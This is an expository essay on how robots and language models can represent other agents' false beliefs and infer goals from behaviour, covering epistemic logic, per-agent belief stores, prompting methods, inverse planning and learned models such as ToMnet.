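Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, imagines a man who thinks there are fairies in his garden and wants to keep them happy. An observer who does not believe in fairies still has to represent the man's belief and goal, perhaps to work out why he leaves milk on the lawn. An agent normally plans using its own beliefs and acts on its own goals. The observer must represent the man's belief and goal without using them in this way, or the observer would start leaving milk for the fairies too. Sloman counts this as part of meta-semantic competence, the ability to represent things that themselves represent.

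To represent the man's belief that there are fairies in the garden, the observer needs a description of the garden as he sees it, separate from its own. A robot could store Ann's belief about the key as a link between her and the key on its own map, marked with the wrong location. This method doesn't work for the fairies because the observer's map has no fairy for the link to point to.

Bolander, in *Seeing is Believing*, discusses two rules of inference that would destroy this separation. Write B(i, φ) for "agent i believes φ".

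- B(a, B(b, φ)) → B(a, φ): whatever a thinks that b believes, a believes too.
- B(a, φ) → B(a, B(b, φ)): whatever a believes, a thinks that b believes too.

An observer who followed the top rule would adopt any belief it attributed to someone else, including a belief in fairies. The bottom rule is egocentric projection, in which the observer attributes its own beliefs to others. Suppose the robot thinks Ann believes the key is in the drawer, but the robot believes it is not. Under the top rule, the robot ends up believing both that the key is in the drawer and that it is not. Under the bottom rule, it takes Ann to believe both. An agent that keeps its beliefs consistent therefore cannot attribute a false belief to anyone while following either rule.

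Language models from 2024 made an error much like the one the bottom rule makes. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) tested them on 13,000 questions about knowledge and belief. When a speaker stated a false belief in the first person and the model only had to confirm that the speaker held it, accuracy was as low as 54.4 per cent, compared with 80.7 per cent for beliefs in the third person.

### Two names for one key

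Suppose the key in the drawer opens both the shed and the safe. The robot knows this, but Ann thinks of it only as the shed key. When the robot reasons about the world, it can swap one name for the other. The shed key is in the drawer, the shed key is the safe key, so the safe key is in the drawer. The general rule, where t₁ and t₂ are names and φ(t₁) is any sentence containing t₁, is:

from t₁ = t₂ and φ(t₁), infer φ(t₂)

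The rule can produce false conclusions when applied inside a belief. The robot would infer "Ann believes that the safe key is in the drawer" from "Ann believes that the shed key is in the drawer". It would then predict that Ann will go straight to the drawer when she wants to open the safe, even though she has no idea where to look.

Philosophers call this problem referential opacity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s Problem* sets out the usual example, in which Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but does not know that he is her colleague Clark Kent. Swapping the names gives "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly", which she would deny. Allowing the swap only if Lois realises that the two are the same man does not help if the check uses the same swapping rule. She surely realises that Superman is Superman, and swapping one of those names gives "Lois realises that Superman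 is Clark Kent", so the check always passes. Philosophers still disagree about how to explain such failures, or explain them away, but a robot can avoid this one by recording Ann's beliefs under the names she would use.

Sloman notes that a similar problem arises when an agent represents what it used to think. Suppose the robot's log shows that it knew yesterday where the shed key was, but it learned only this morning that this key also opens the safe. It must not conclude that it knew yesterday where the safe key was. A self-monitoring agent with a long memory therefore benefits from keeping its past beliefs apart from its current ones, even if it never encounters another agent.

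Sloman mentions two ways for an agent to keep another agent's beliefs apart from its own. One is to add belief operators to the agent's logic. The other is to change the agent's architecture so that it can hold information in an "encapsulated" form that blocks the information's normal uses.

### Belief operators and possible worlds

Dynamic epistemic logic takes the first route. Bolander uses it to formalise false-belief tasks, with the aim of building robots that can pass them.

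A model in this logic contains a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things might be, one of which is the actual world. Every agent has links from each world to the worlds it would consider possible there. "Ann believes φ" is true if φ holds in every world that her links lead to from the actual one. If Ann had forgotten whether she left the key in the drawer or on the shelf, her links would lead to some worlds where it is in the drawer and some where it is on the shelf. She would believe that the key is in one of the two places, but would not have a belief about which one. When she has a false belief about where the key is, her links lead only to worlds where it is somewhere other than its actual location.

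Events have a similar structure. Each event has a precondition, which must hold for it to happen, and a postcondition, which lists what it changes. Links between events show what each agent believes is happening. When the robot moves the key in Ann's absence, the event model contains two events, "move" and "nothing". The robot's link from "move" leads back to "move", because it knows what it is doing, while Ann's leads to "nothing".

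To find the state after an event, the robot pairs worlds with events, a calculation called the product update:

- Worlds: (w, e) is a new world if the precondition of e holds at w.
- Links: agent i has a link from (w, e) to (v, f) if i has a link from w to v and a link from e to f.
- Facts: p holds at (w, e) if e makes p true, or if p held at w and e does not make it false.

Before the move there is one world, w, where the key is in the drawer, and both agents have a link from w to w. Neither event has a precondition, so w pairs with both. The key is on the shelf in (w, move), which is the new actual world, and still in the drawer in (w, nothing). Ann has links from w to w and from "move" to "nothing", so she gets a link from (w, move) to (w, nothing). The robot's link from (w, move) leads back to (w, move).

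| Step | Actual world | World Ann considers possible | World the robot considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann holds the key | Key in her hand | Key in her hand | Key in her hand |
| She puts it in the drawer | Key in drawer | Key in drawer | Key in drawer |
| She leaves | Key in drawer | Key in drawer | Key in drawer |
| The robot moves it | Key on shelf | Key in drawer | Key on shelf |
| She returns | Key on shelf | Key in drawer | Key on shelf |

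In the final state, "the key is on the shelf", "the robot believes the key is on the shelf" and "Ann believes the key is in the drawer" are all true. The same model contains beliefs about beliefs, such as Ann's belief that the robot also thinks the key is in the drawer.

Bolander points out a flaw in this version. The event model already specifies that Ann misses the move, so if she stays in the room and the robot applies the same model, she still ends up with a false belief, which is absurd. He therefore attaches conditions to the links. Ann's link from "move" leads to "move" if she currently sees the robot, and otherwise to "nothing". Whether she sees the robot is now a fact in the state, which changes when she leaves or comes to the window. One action then covers the cases where Ann is away, in the room or at the window. It needs only two events, whereas without the conditions it would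 need 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 for n agents, or 513 for ten.

Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, implemented a version of this on Pepper, a humanoid robot. Fifty people unfamiliar with the robot acted out the story in pairs, using coloured cubes and boxes. The robot correctly determined the false belief in all 25 runs. In most runs, though, the cameras missed something, often because a cube moved too fast, and the person had to repeat the action.

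It is easier to give Ann a false belief in this logic than to correct it. Suppose the robot tells her that the key is on the shelf. A standard announcement deletes every world where the announced fact is false, including the only world Ann considered possible. Her links then lead to no world. Since she believes whatever holds in all the worlds her links lead to, she believes everything, including that the key is in the drawer and that it isn't. The same would happen if she saw the key as she came in. Bolander recommends a richer model that ranks worlds by plausibility, so that Ann can fall back on a world she had thought unlikely. Dissing and Bolander's robot also takes its own view of the room to be correct. Its model cannot represent the robot's own false beliefs, so it contains nothing for a self-monitor to correct.

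Referential opacity requires one more addition, because the basic units in Bolander's version are whole statements such as "the marble is in the box", with no names inside them to swap. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logic for Epistemic Social Network Dynamics (Extended Version)* (2019) adds names that can refer to different people in different worlds. In its example, two thieves use the code names Tokyo and Berlin, and the police officer outside does not know which is which. "Tokyo" refers to one thief in some worlds and to his partner in others, so the officer can believe something about Tokyo without believing it about a particular man. Likewise, if "the safe key" refers to a different key in some of the worlds Ann considers possible, the faulty inference about the safe no longer follows.

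### A separate store for each agent

An engineer can get much the same result without a belief operator by giving a robot a separate database for each person. Dissing and Bolander describe one such robot, which Cynthia Breazeal and colleagues built in 2009. It added a perception to a person's database only if it judged that the person could see the thing too. As with Samsonovich's labelled mental states, the robot can run its ordinary reasoning on Ann's database, as long as it keeps the results there.

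Keeping separate databases also stops the robot from wrongly swapping the two names when it reasons about Ann's beliefs. "The shed key is the safe key" is an entry in the robot's database but not in Ann's, so when the robot reasons from her database, it has no basis for replacing "the shed key" with "the safe key".

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, measured how much such a store helps a system built on a language model. An event enters a character's store if the character could see or hear it, or carried it out. Each record also keeps its source. In one example, Jessica tells Kevin that a magazine is in the bedroom cabinet. Kevin's store should record this as something Jessica told him, not something he saw, because he might later have reason to doubt it.

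To test the separate stores, Liao and colleagues took 50 short stories and independently varied where an object went and whether a character could observe the move. When the character missed the move, the system gave the character's belief correctly 22 per cent of the time without separate stores and 99 per cent with them. Both versions always gave the object's real location correctly, so the errors didn't come from losing track of the object. The 22 per cent figure may not hold for current models, since the main results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

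The two solutions are more similar than they look. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a character's view of a story step by step. If the character can observe the current state, the system copies it. If not, the system carries over what the character believed before and revises it only with events the character did observe. Ann's view of the key therefore stays at "in the drawer" while she is out, as in the table above. The paper defines "Ann believes φ" as "φ holds in Ann's constructed view", and shows that belief defined this way obeys a standard logic of belief called KD45. In that logic, people believe what follows from their beliefs, never hold contradictory beliefs, and are always right about what they do and do not believe. This last condition amounts to perfect self-monitoring, which is a strong assumption.

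Accuracy also depends on what the store contains. When Lei and colleagues replaced each character's current beliefs with a list of the events the character had observed, accuracy on 400 questions, many about nested beliefs, fell from 100 to 93 per cent with GPT-5.4 and from 99.5 to 88.25 per cent with the smaller Gemma 4. With a list of events, the model has to work out the belief again for every question.

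Sloman points out that encapsulation is also useful for telling stories, remembering the past and planning. An agent considering an action must not treat the consequences it imagines as beliefs about the present. Lewis and Sarkadi's reflective layer would already need this separation for its what-if reasoning about proposed actions. An engineer might reuse that mechanism for Ann's beliefs, but would have to add the test for what to store as hers.

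### Filtering the story with a prompt

SimToM creates a temporary store of this kind using only prompts. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) bases the method on Goldman's simulation theory. The first prompt gives a language model the story and asks which events a named character knows about. The second contains only those events, followed by the question. In the paper's example, a woman fills a cup with whole milk, a man secretly replaces it with oat milk, and the woman adds cinnamon. A model that has read the whole story tends to answer oat milk with cinnamon when asked which drink she believes the customer got. SimToM's second prompt leaves out the man's replacement, so it doesn't mention oat milk.

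With GPT-3.5, the method raised accuracy on false-belief questions in one benchmark from 41 to 70.5 per cent. Putting both steps into a single prompt lowered it to about 51 per cent. So removing the hidden facts from the model's input was much more effective than asking the model to disregard them.

Those models are now old, but Lei and colleagues have tried SimToM on newer ones. The table shows accuracy on questions about what one character believes. Hi-ToM uses simple stories about moved objects, and FanToM uses conversations that people join and leave.

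| Model | Hi-ToM, step-by-step prompt | Hi-ToM, SimToM | FanToM, step-by-step prompt | FanToM, SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.8% | 92.5% | 89.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 91.3% | 77.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.0% | 87.5% | 78.5% | 89.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 93.8% | 91.3% | 63.5% | 71.3% |

SimToM still helps with the conversations, but on the simple stories it lowers the accuracy of three of the four models, by at most seven questions out of 80. One possible reason is that newer models often do the filtering themselves. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which write out a line of thought before answering, take a character's perspective without being prompted. An extra filtering step would then add little, and it could leave out something the character knew.

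Some later uses of SimToM lose its encapsulation because they don't withhold the hidden facts from the model when it answers. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) puts both the notes on the character's perspective and the original story in the second prompt, and instructs the model to use only the notes. Keeping the hidden facts out of the answer then depends on how well the model follows that instruction.

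*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested how well models withhold facts in their input. In one scene, a game character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. The model playing the character can read the Spanish, and its input lists the languages the character knows. Each scene had a twin with a different hidden fact. To allow for lucky guesses, Zhang used the rate at which replies named the twin's fact as a baseline and subtracted it. Across 11 open-weight models, characters used speech they could not understand at a rate 67 percentage points above the baseline. For speech they could not hear, the rate was 72 points above it. Most of the models could correctly state what the character had heard or understood. In a related test, the hidden fact also changed where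 characters chose to search, which is the mistake a robot makes when it expects Ann to go to the shelf.

Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked. GPT-6 Sol stayed within one percentage point of the baseline, and Claude Opus 5.5 within about five. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 26 points when its input only listed the character's languages, but fell to 3 with more reasoning. So a strong model can often keep another agent's view apart from its own without storing it separately. But this may depend on incidental details. Changing the input's layout and wording raised the leak of unheard speech from near zero to 13 points in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 21 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Giving the models only what the character could observe stopped the leak.

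### Why a confidence score has no room for Ann's belief

The robot is 98 per cent confident in its own belief that the key is on the shelf. Ann's belief has a different content, which a confidence monitor cannot represent. The remaining 2 per cent is the robot's own doubt, not Ann's belief, and she may be entirely sure that the key is in the drawer.

A more detailed monitor would not help either. It might assign a probability to every possible location of the key, but these would still be the robot's probabilities. The robot needs a second set, attributed to Ann, that changes only when she learns something. Sloman draws a related distinction between systems that handle only changing numerical values and systems that can represent structured states of affairs. "Ann believes the key is in the drawer" is structured information, with a believer, an object and a place.

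A score becomes useful once the robot has stored this second content. In *DEL-ToM*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) had small language models write out step by step what each character in a story believes. They trained a separate model to score the steps, using labels from a simulator based on dynamic epistemic logic, and used the scores to choose among as many as 1,024 attempts. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters improved from 47.4 to 81.0 per cent on Hi-ToM. Choosing the most common answer instead of using the scores did not help. Agreement among a model's attempts is a common measure of its confidence, so this result fits the argument, though only indirectly. The attempts that the trained model scored already stated what a character believed.

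### What the separation costs

A robot that works among 30 people has to decide, for every event it notices, which of 30 belief stores to update. Language models need longer inputs and outputs to keep beliefs separate. With GPT-5.4, Lei and colleagues measured about 900 tokens (word fragments) per FanToM question for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 4,000 for SimToM and 8,700 for their own method. Dynamic epistemic logic uses one model for everyone, but Dissing and Bolander's update makes two copies of every world for each action, so one world could become 1,024 after ten actions. In one of their demonstrations with ten actions, only four of these worlds still mattered to anyone's beliefs, and the robot could drop the rest. Planning is harder still, because no algorithm can tell in every case whether a plan exists in the full logic.

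Both solutions also depend on guesses about what the other agent perceived. Ann may have been facing the window without looking through it. To measure the effect of poor guesses, Wilf and colleagues had people do the filtering instead of GPT-3.5, and the model's accuracy on the false-belief questions rose from 70.5 to 96 per cent. Current models still make such mistakes. Some of the remaining errors in Lei and colleagues' method occurred because the language model treated characters who joined a conversation late as if they had heard all of it.

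A filter can only remove things from what the robot knows, so it can't supply what Ann knows and the robot doesn't, such as whether she has a spare key in her bag. When Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on 30 questions about real-life situations, the first step often had to fill in what a person was thinking, and GPT-3.5 sometimes invented it.

Another difficulty is that, in the usual logics of belief, Ann believes everything that follows from her beliefs. If she knows that the robot puts stray keys on the shelf at noon, that her key counts as stray, and that it is now one o'clock, she believes that her key is on the shelf. A real person may never put these facts together. Because of such idealisations, *Towards a Logical Formalisation of Theory of Mind* questions whether epistemic logic can model how real agents think about each other. With separate stores, the robot adds a conclusion to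 Ann's beliefs only when it runs an inference on her store, but the designer then has to decide which inferences to run.

Ann may also suspect things she has not seen. Bolander admits that Sally, in the original task, might suspect that Anne has moved the marble if she knows Anne wants it for herself, but he leaves such suspicions out. If Ann has often found her keys on the shelf, she may look there first, and the robot may discover her suspicion only by watching where she goes.

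## Inferring what another agent wants and believes from what it does

Suppose Ann comes back and walks straight to the shelf. The robot had recorded that she believes the key is in the drawer, and now it has reason to doubt that record. She may have guessed that the robot moved the key. But she may also have come for a book on the same shelf and may still believe the key is in the drawer. The robot can't tell which from her walk alone.

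If the robot stores its own goals and beliefs explicitly, its self-monitor can read them. But the robot has to infer Ann's goals and beliefs from what she does, and because her actions depend on both together, it has to infer both at once.

### Planning in reverse

A planner takes a goal and some beliefs and produces an action. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed that people understand each other by doing this in reverse, asking which mental states would make the observed action sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, applied the idea to beliefs and desires jointly. According to Cuzzolin, Bayesian methods are still the mainstream way to handle uncertainty in machine theory of mind. They use Bayes' rule:

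P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

The last factor is the prior, which is how likely the observer thought each combination of goal and belief before seeing anything. The factor before it is the likelihood, which is how probable the actions would be if the agent had that goal and that belief. Most models calculate it with a softmax rule:

P(a | goal, belief) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(a′))

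Here U(a) is how well action a serves the goal if the belief is true, minus a penalty for taking the action, and the sum is over all available actions. β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at a high β it almost always chooses the best one. In between, it makes small mistakes more often than large ones.

To find U(a), the observer has to plan as if it were the other agent, once for each combination of goal and belief it considers. A robot could use its own planner for this, as in Goldman's account of simulation.

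### A walk past a café

A robot watches a woman approach a café and walk past it. Before she walked past, the robot thought there was a 0.7 chance that she wanted coffee and, independently, a 0.8 chance that she thought the café was open. If she wanted coffee and thought the café was open, she would walk past with probability 0.05. Otherwise, the probability was 0.9.

| Wants coffee | Thinks it is open | Prior | Chance of walking past | Prior × chance | Posterior |
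|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.066 |
| Yes | No | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.126 | 0.297 |
| No | Yes | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.216 | 0.509 |
| No | No | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.054 | 0.127 |

The products add up to 0.424, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The chance that she wants coffee has fallen from 0.7 to about 0.36, and the chance that she thinks the café is closed has risen from 0.2 to about 0.42. The walk is evidence for both explanations, and the robot cannot tell which is right.

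It also cannot store the two results separately, because the goal and the belief are no longer independent, as they were before the walk. If the robot now learned that she thinks the café is closed, the chance that she wants coffee would go back up to 0.7, because the belief would fully explain why she walked past. Multiplying the separate figures, 0.36 and 0.42, would give a 0.15 chance that she wants coffee and thinks the café is closed, but the correct figure is 0.30. A robot that infers beliefs from behaviour therefore needs to store a probability for each combination of goal and belief, unlike the belief stores in the previous section, which held one definite belief at a time.

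The table below shows how several further observations would change the result, which can guide what the robot looks for next. The figures for the other café are based on a 0.6 probability that she goes in if she wants coffee and 0.02 if she does not.

| Next observation | Wants coffee | Thought the café was closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 42% |
| She walks past again, with the same goal and belief | 32% | 45% |
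| She goes into another café | 94% | 78% |
| Someone tells her it is open, and she turns back | 84% | 72% |
| Someone tells her it is open, and she walks on | 3% | 22% |

The robot learns almost nothing from seeing her walk past again. Even after a hundred walks, the figures would stay at about 32 and 45 per cent, because both explanations predict the same thing every time. The robot needs an observation for which they predict different things, such as her going into another café, which only someone who wants coffee is likely to do. Instead of waiting for this, a robot that can speak could tell her that the café is open, which would change her belief but not her goal. If she then walks on, she probably never wanted coffee.

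### Food trucks

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested whether people reason like this. In their main example, a hungry student can choose from Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks, but the campus has only two parking spots. He leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Although the Mexican truck never appears, most observers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot.

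The model of Baker and colleagues splits the likelihood into three parts:

P(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | P, B₀) × P(P | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

S is the situation, P is what the agent perceives, B₀ and B₁ are its beliefs before and after perceiving it, D is its desires, and A is its action. B stands for B₀ and B₁ together. The rightmost term is the prior. Moving left from there, P(P | S) covers perception, under the assumption that the agent notices everything in its line of sight, P(B₁ | P, B₀) covers how it updates its beliefs, and P(A | B₁, D) is the softmax rule. An observer can therefore infer a belief forward from what the agent saw or backward from what it did. The robot reasoned forward when it inferred that Ann did not know about the move, but it has to reason backward when she unexpectedly goes to the shelf.

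In the first experiment, 16 people watched 73 short animations and rated how much the agent liked each truck and what it had expected to find in the far spot. In the second, 176 people saw only the agent's path and had to work out where three food carts were. Baker and colleagues compared their full model with two versions that each lacked one component, and with a simple formula based only on cues from the agent's movement. The table shows how well each correlated with people's answers.

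| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing the agent's uncertainty about the world made the model worse at inferring both desires and beliefs. This fits the café example, since a robot that assumed the woman knew the café was open would be too sure that she did not want coffee. However, the formula based on movement cues did as well as the full model at inferring beliefs. Baker and colleagues point out that its predictions were mostly bunched into two groups, and that they had to refit its weights for each experiment, with 10 weights in the first and 48 in the second.

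The second experiment also bears on a problem from the previous section. Filtering the robot's own knowledge cannot reveal what Ann knows and the robot doesn't, but inverse planning sometimes can. If Ann has locked herself out but walks calmly up to the door and reaches into her bag, the robot can infer that she has a spare key there.

These correlations show that the model agrees with people, but not that either is right, because the agent was a moving triangle and there was no fact about what it wanted. Baker and colleagues also left out five animations because no rational agent would have behaved as the triangle did in them. The researchers suggest that people may well overestimate how rational others are. If so, a robot that copied human judgements would also copy this mistake.

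The amount of computation is another difficulty. For the carts, the model had to compute a plan for each of 24 possible worlds and each belief the agent might have started with. Finding the best plan under uncertainty is intractable in general, although approximate methods can handle problems with millions of states.

### Learning to predict agents from examples

The designer of an inverse planner has to specify how the other agent perceives, plans and makes mistakes. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, tried to learn all of this from examples instead. Their system, ToMnet, is eight years old, but researchers still use it as the standard example of the learned approach. It consists of three neural networks:

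- The character network reads records of what an agent did in the past, turns each one into a list of numbers, and adds the lists together. The result summarises what this agent is like.
- The mental-state network reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode, together with the character summary, and produces a second list of numbers.
- The prediction network takes both lists and the current state of the world, and predicts the agent's next action, which object it will pick up, and where it will spend its time.

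Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on simulated agents moving around small grids. Its weights came to represent what the agents had in common, much like a prior, while the list of numbers it computed for each agent represented what was particular to that agent. For agents that moved at random with fixed probabilities, the researchers could calculate the exact Bayesian prediction, and ToMnet came close to it. Some agents without memory explored by keeping a wall on their right and others by keeping it on their left, and ToMnet separated the two groups although nobody had specified this distinction.

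For the false-belief test, the agents could see only a five-by-five square around themselves. Each agent had a favourite object but had to visit another location first, and sometimes the objects swapped places as it arrived there. Agents that saw the swap usually did not go to where their favourite had been, while those that could not see it still did. ToMnet saw the whole grid, including every swap, but it correctly predicted that an agent that missed a swap would act on outdated information, without any rule about what agents can see.

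It is unclear how much of this is theory of mind. ToMnet-N, a replication in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), also made accurate predictions in a false-belief test. Its authors attribute most of this accuracy to patterns in the training data, about 10 per cent of which consisted of false-belief scenarios. That explanation fits the original ToMnet less well, because Rabinowitz and colleagues got much the same results from a version that had never seen a swap during training.

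A simpler rule might explain both, though. The agents in these grids saw only within a certain distance, so ToMnet could have learned that distant changes do not affect an agent's next step, without learning anything about seeing. Consistent with this, it predicted that the effect of a swap would fade gradually with distance instead of stopping where the agent's view ended. When the agents had different fields of view, ToMnet inferred from past behaviour how far each could see, but this was still a distance. A distance rule would fail for Ann, who is far from the key but sees the robot move it because she is at the window. A test with windows and walls that block the view could distinguish a rule about distance from one about seeing.

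ToMnet also did not predict what an agent believed. To add this, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report where they believed each object was, then trained ToMnet to predict those reports. The researchers doubt this method would scale, because it needs direct access to other agents' beliefs during training.

### Separate outputs for beliefs and desires

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) combines learning with the explicit beliefs and desires of inverse planning. Explicit beliefs matter if a robot has to predict what Ann would do if she believed something else, for instance when deciding whether to tell her about the key. ToMnet would mix her belief with everything else in a list of numbers, so the robot could not change the belief separately.

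The system works with simulated pedestrians who walk between 24 places in six categories, such as food, study and exercise. Each walker has fixed preferences and a list of the places she believes are open. All the places are actually open, so her only false beliefs are that some place is closed. For each walk, the simulator picks a category according to her preferences, then a place in that category that she believes is open, and sends her there by a nearly shortest route.

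The model, BDIBottleneck, gets its name from belief, desire and intention. It has three encoders, neural networks that turn walks into lists of numbers. One reads ten of the walker's past walks and produces z_d, another reads five recent walks and produces z_r, and the third reads the current walk so far and produces z_τ. The rest of the model then calculates:

- desires: π̂ = softmax(W_d z_d + c_d)
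- beliefs: b̂ = σ(W_b [z_d, z_r] + c_b)
- goal: ĝ = softmax(MLP([π̂, b̂, z_τ]))

W and c are weights the model learns, σ turns each number into a probability, and MLP is a small neural network. The desire output, π̂, is a set of 24 preferences that add up to 1. The belief output, b̂, gives, for each place, a separate probability that the walker believes it is open. To estimate b̂, the model compares her usual habits with her recent ones, because someone who used to go to a library every week and has stopped may think it has closed.

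The bottleneck is in the last line, where the network that predicts the goal gets information about past walks only through π̂ and b̂. Someone can therefore change an entry in b̂, rerun that line, and see how the prediction changes.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three errors:

L = L_goal + L_desire + 5 × L_belief

L_goal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true destination. L_desire measures how far π̂ is from the walker's true preferences (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and L_belief measures the error in b̂ (cross-entropy). Within L_belief, a place the walker believes is closed counts five times as much as one she believes is open, because closed places are rare.

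Doering and colleagues compared BDIBottleneck with five other models. VisitFrequency always predicts the places the walker has visited most. BToM (Informed) is an inverse planner with a correct description of how walkers choose routes, so it gives a rough upper limit on accuracy. GoalPredictor receives only the current walk, and ContextGoalPredictor also receives the past walks. AuxContext is the most important comparison. It has the same encoders as BDIBottleneck and learns to predict beliefs and desires from the same labels, but the part that predicts the goal takes the encoders' output directly instead of going through π̂ and b̂. The table shows how often each model's top choice was the true destination. A random guess would be right 4 per cent of the time.

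| Model | Familiar walkers, half the walk | Familiar walkers, whole walk | New walkers and new false beliefs, half the walk | New walkers and new false beliefs, whole walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisitFrequency | 12.3% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| GoalPredictor | 28.0% | 44.4% | 27.5% | 43.8% |
| ContextGoalPredictor | 31.5% | 45.8% | 28.3% | 41.5% |
| AuxContext | 31.5% | 47.9% | 28.8% | 44.9% |
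| BDIBottleneck | 36.3% | 55.6% | 38.0% | 55.9% |
| BToM (Informed) | 34.8% | 93.1% | 39.8% | 94.2% |

Halfway through a walk, BDIBottleneck does about as well as the inverse planner, although it has no built-in model of how walkers choose routes. By the end, it does much worse, because the inverse planner can identify the destination for which the whole route is short, while BDIBottleneck averages over all the steps and has no signal that the walker has arrived.

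BDIBottleneck's lead over AuxContext may not be reliable. In a robustness check with five training runs per model, AuxContext averaged 25.3 per cent on familiar walkers and BDIBottleneck 19.6. Doering and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of the bottleneck is that people can edit it, not that it makes better predictions.

### The untidy result for beliefs

The model's predictions shifted as expected when the researchers edited its desire output. Halfway through a walk, they replaced the walker's inferred preferences with those of someone who wanted, say, food, and kept her inferred beliefs and the walk the same. The predicted probability of her going to a place in the new category rose by 13 to 15 percentage points on average when they used typical preferences inferred by the model, and by about 33 or 34 points when they wrote in a preference for that category alone.

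To test the belief output, the researchers used walks whose destination was among the walker's three favourites. They marked that destination as closed and the other places in the same category as open. The probability of the destination fell by only 1.5 points for familiar walkers and 2.4 points for new ones. The alternatives gained about half a point, and not consistently. Because each walker contributed many walks, the researchers also tested each walker's average result. The fall was then clear for new walkers (p = 0.0006) but borderline for familiar ones (p = 0.052).

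These falls are much too small. In the simulator, nobody ever walks to a place she believes is closed, so the probability should drop to zero. Even if the model had spread its probability evenly over all 24 places, the destination's probability should have fallen by about 4 percentage points. The model's predictions change in the right direction but reflect little of the new information about the walker's belief.

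When Doering and colleagues removed the belief output altogether, accuracy at predicting destinations changed by no more than one percentage point. The goal network evidently didn't need the belief output, so training did little to make the network use it.

The inferred beliefs are not very accurate either. The model correctly inferred 76 per cent of the entries in a walker's list of beliefs. But walkers believed about 86 per cent of the places were open, so a model that always answered "open" would have scored higher. A fairer measure is the F1 score for closed places, which combines how many of them the model finds with how often its "closed" answers are right. On familiar walkers, the model scored 0.39, compared with about 0.24 for answering "closed" every time, so it had learned something about false beliefs, but not much.

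Doering and colleagues think the problem is mainly that false beliefs were rare. When they made false beliefs more common, F1 rose to 0.52. But answering "closed" every time would then score about 0.46, so the rise may only reflect the larger number of closed places.

In a harder test, they edited the model's beliefs or desires, gave a simulated walker the same new mental state, and let the simulator choose her destination. Her choice was among the five places the model ranked most likely in 33 to 47 per cent of cases, compared with about 21 per cent for five random places. The model's top prediction matched her choice in 6 to 22 per cent of cases. When false beliefs were as rare as in the main experiment, marking the destination as closed slightly raised its probability in this test.

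A robot deciding whether to tell Ann that her key has moved needs to predict the effect of a change in her beliefs, but this model is much better at predicting the effect of a change in desires.

It would also be hard to train the model on real people. It learned from simulated walkers whose exact beliefs and preferences were available as labels, and nobody has such labels for real crowds. Real people also change their beliefs during a walk, go to places that are not on a list of 24, and sometimes take a long route for no obvious reason. Doering and colleagues suggest replacing the labels with indirect evidence. The places people visit are some evidence of their preferences, and a change of route just after the announcement of a station closure is some evidence of their beliefs. This is the café method, with a public announcement in place of someone telling the woman that the café is open.

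### When the agent's rationality is unknown

All the inferences so far depend heavily on the assumption that people mostly do what serves their goals. In the café example, if β were half as large, the chance that the woman would walk past a café she wanted to visit and thought was open would be 19 per cent instead of 5. Seeing her walk past would then lower the chance that she wants coffee to only 48 per cent, instead of 36. If β were negative, so that she tended to do whatever served her goals worst, seeing her walk past would raise that chance to 95 per cent.

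It might seem that the robot could learn how rational she is by watching her for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that in general it cannot. They describe a person by a reward function R, which states what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour in every possible situation is her policy, π. The observer's task is to find p and R such that

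p(R) = π

For any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed policy. Suppose the robot knew exactly what Ann would do in every situation. All of these descriptions would still fit:

- She wants her key and is fairly good at getting what she wants, but she makes mistakes and sometimes has false beliefs.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she does it perfectly.
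- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function.
- She wants the opposite of what the top description says, and she is as bad at getting it as that description says she is good at getting her key.

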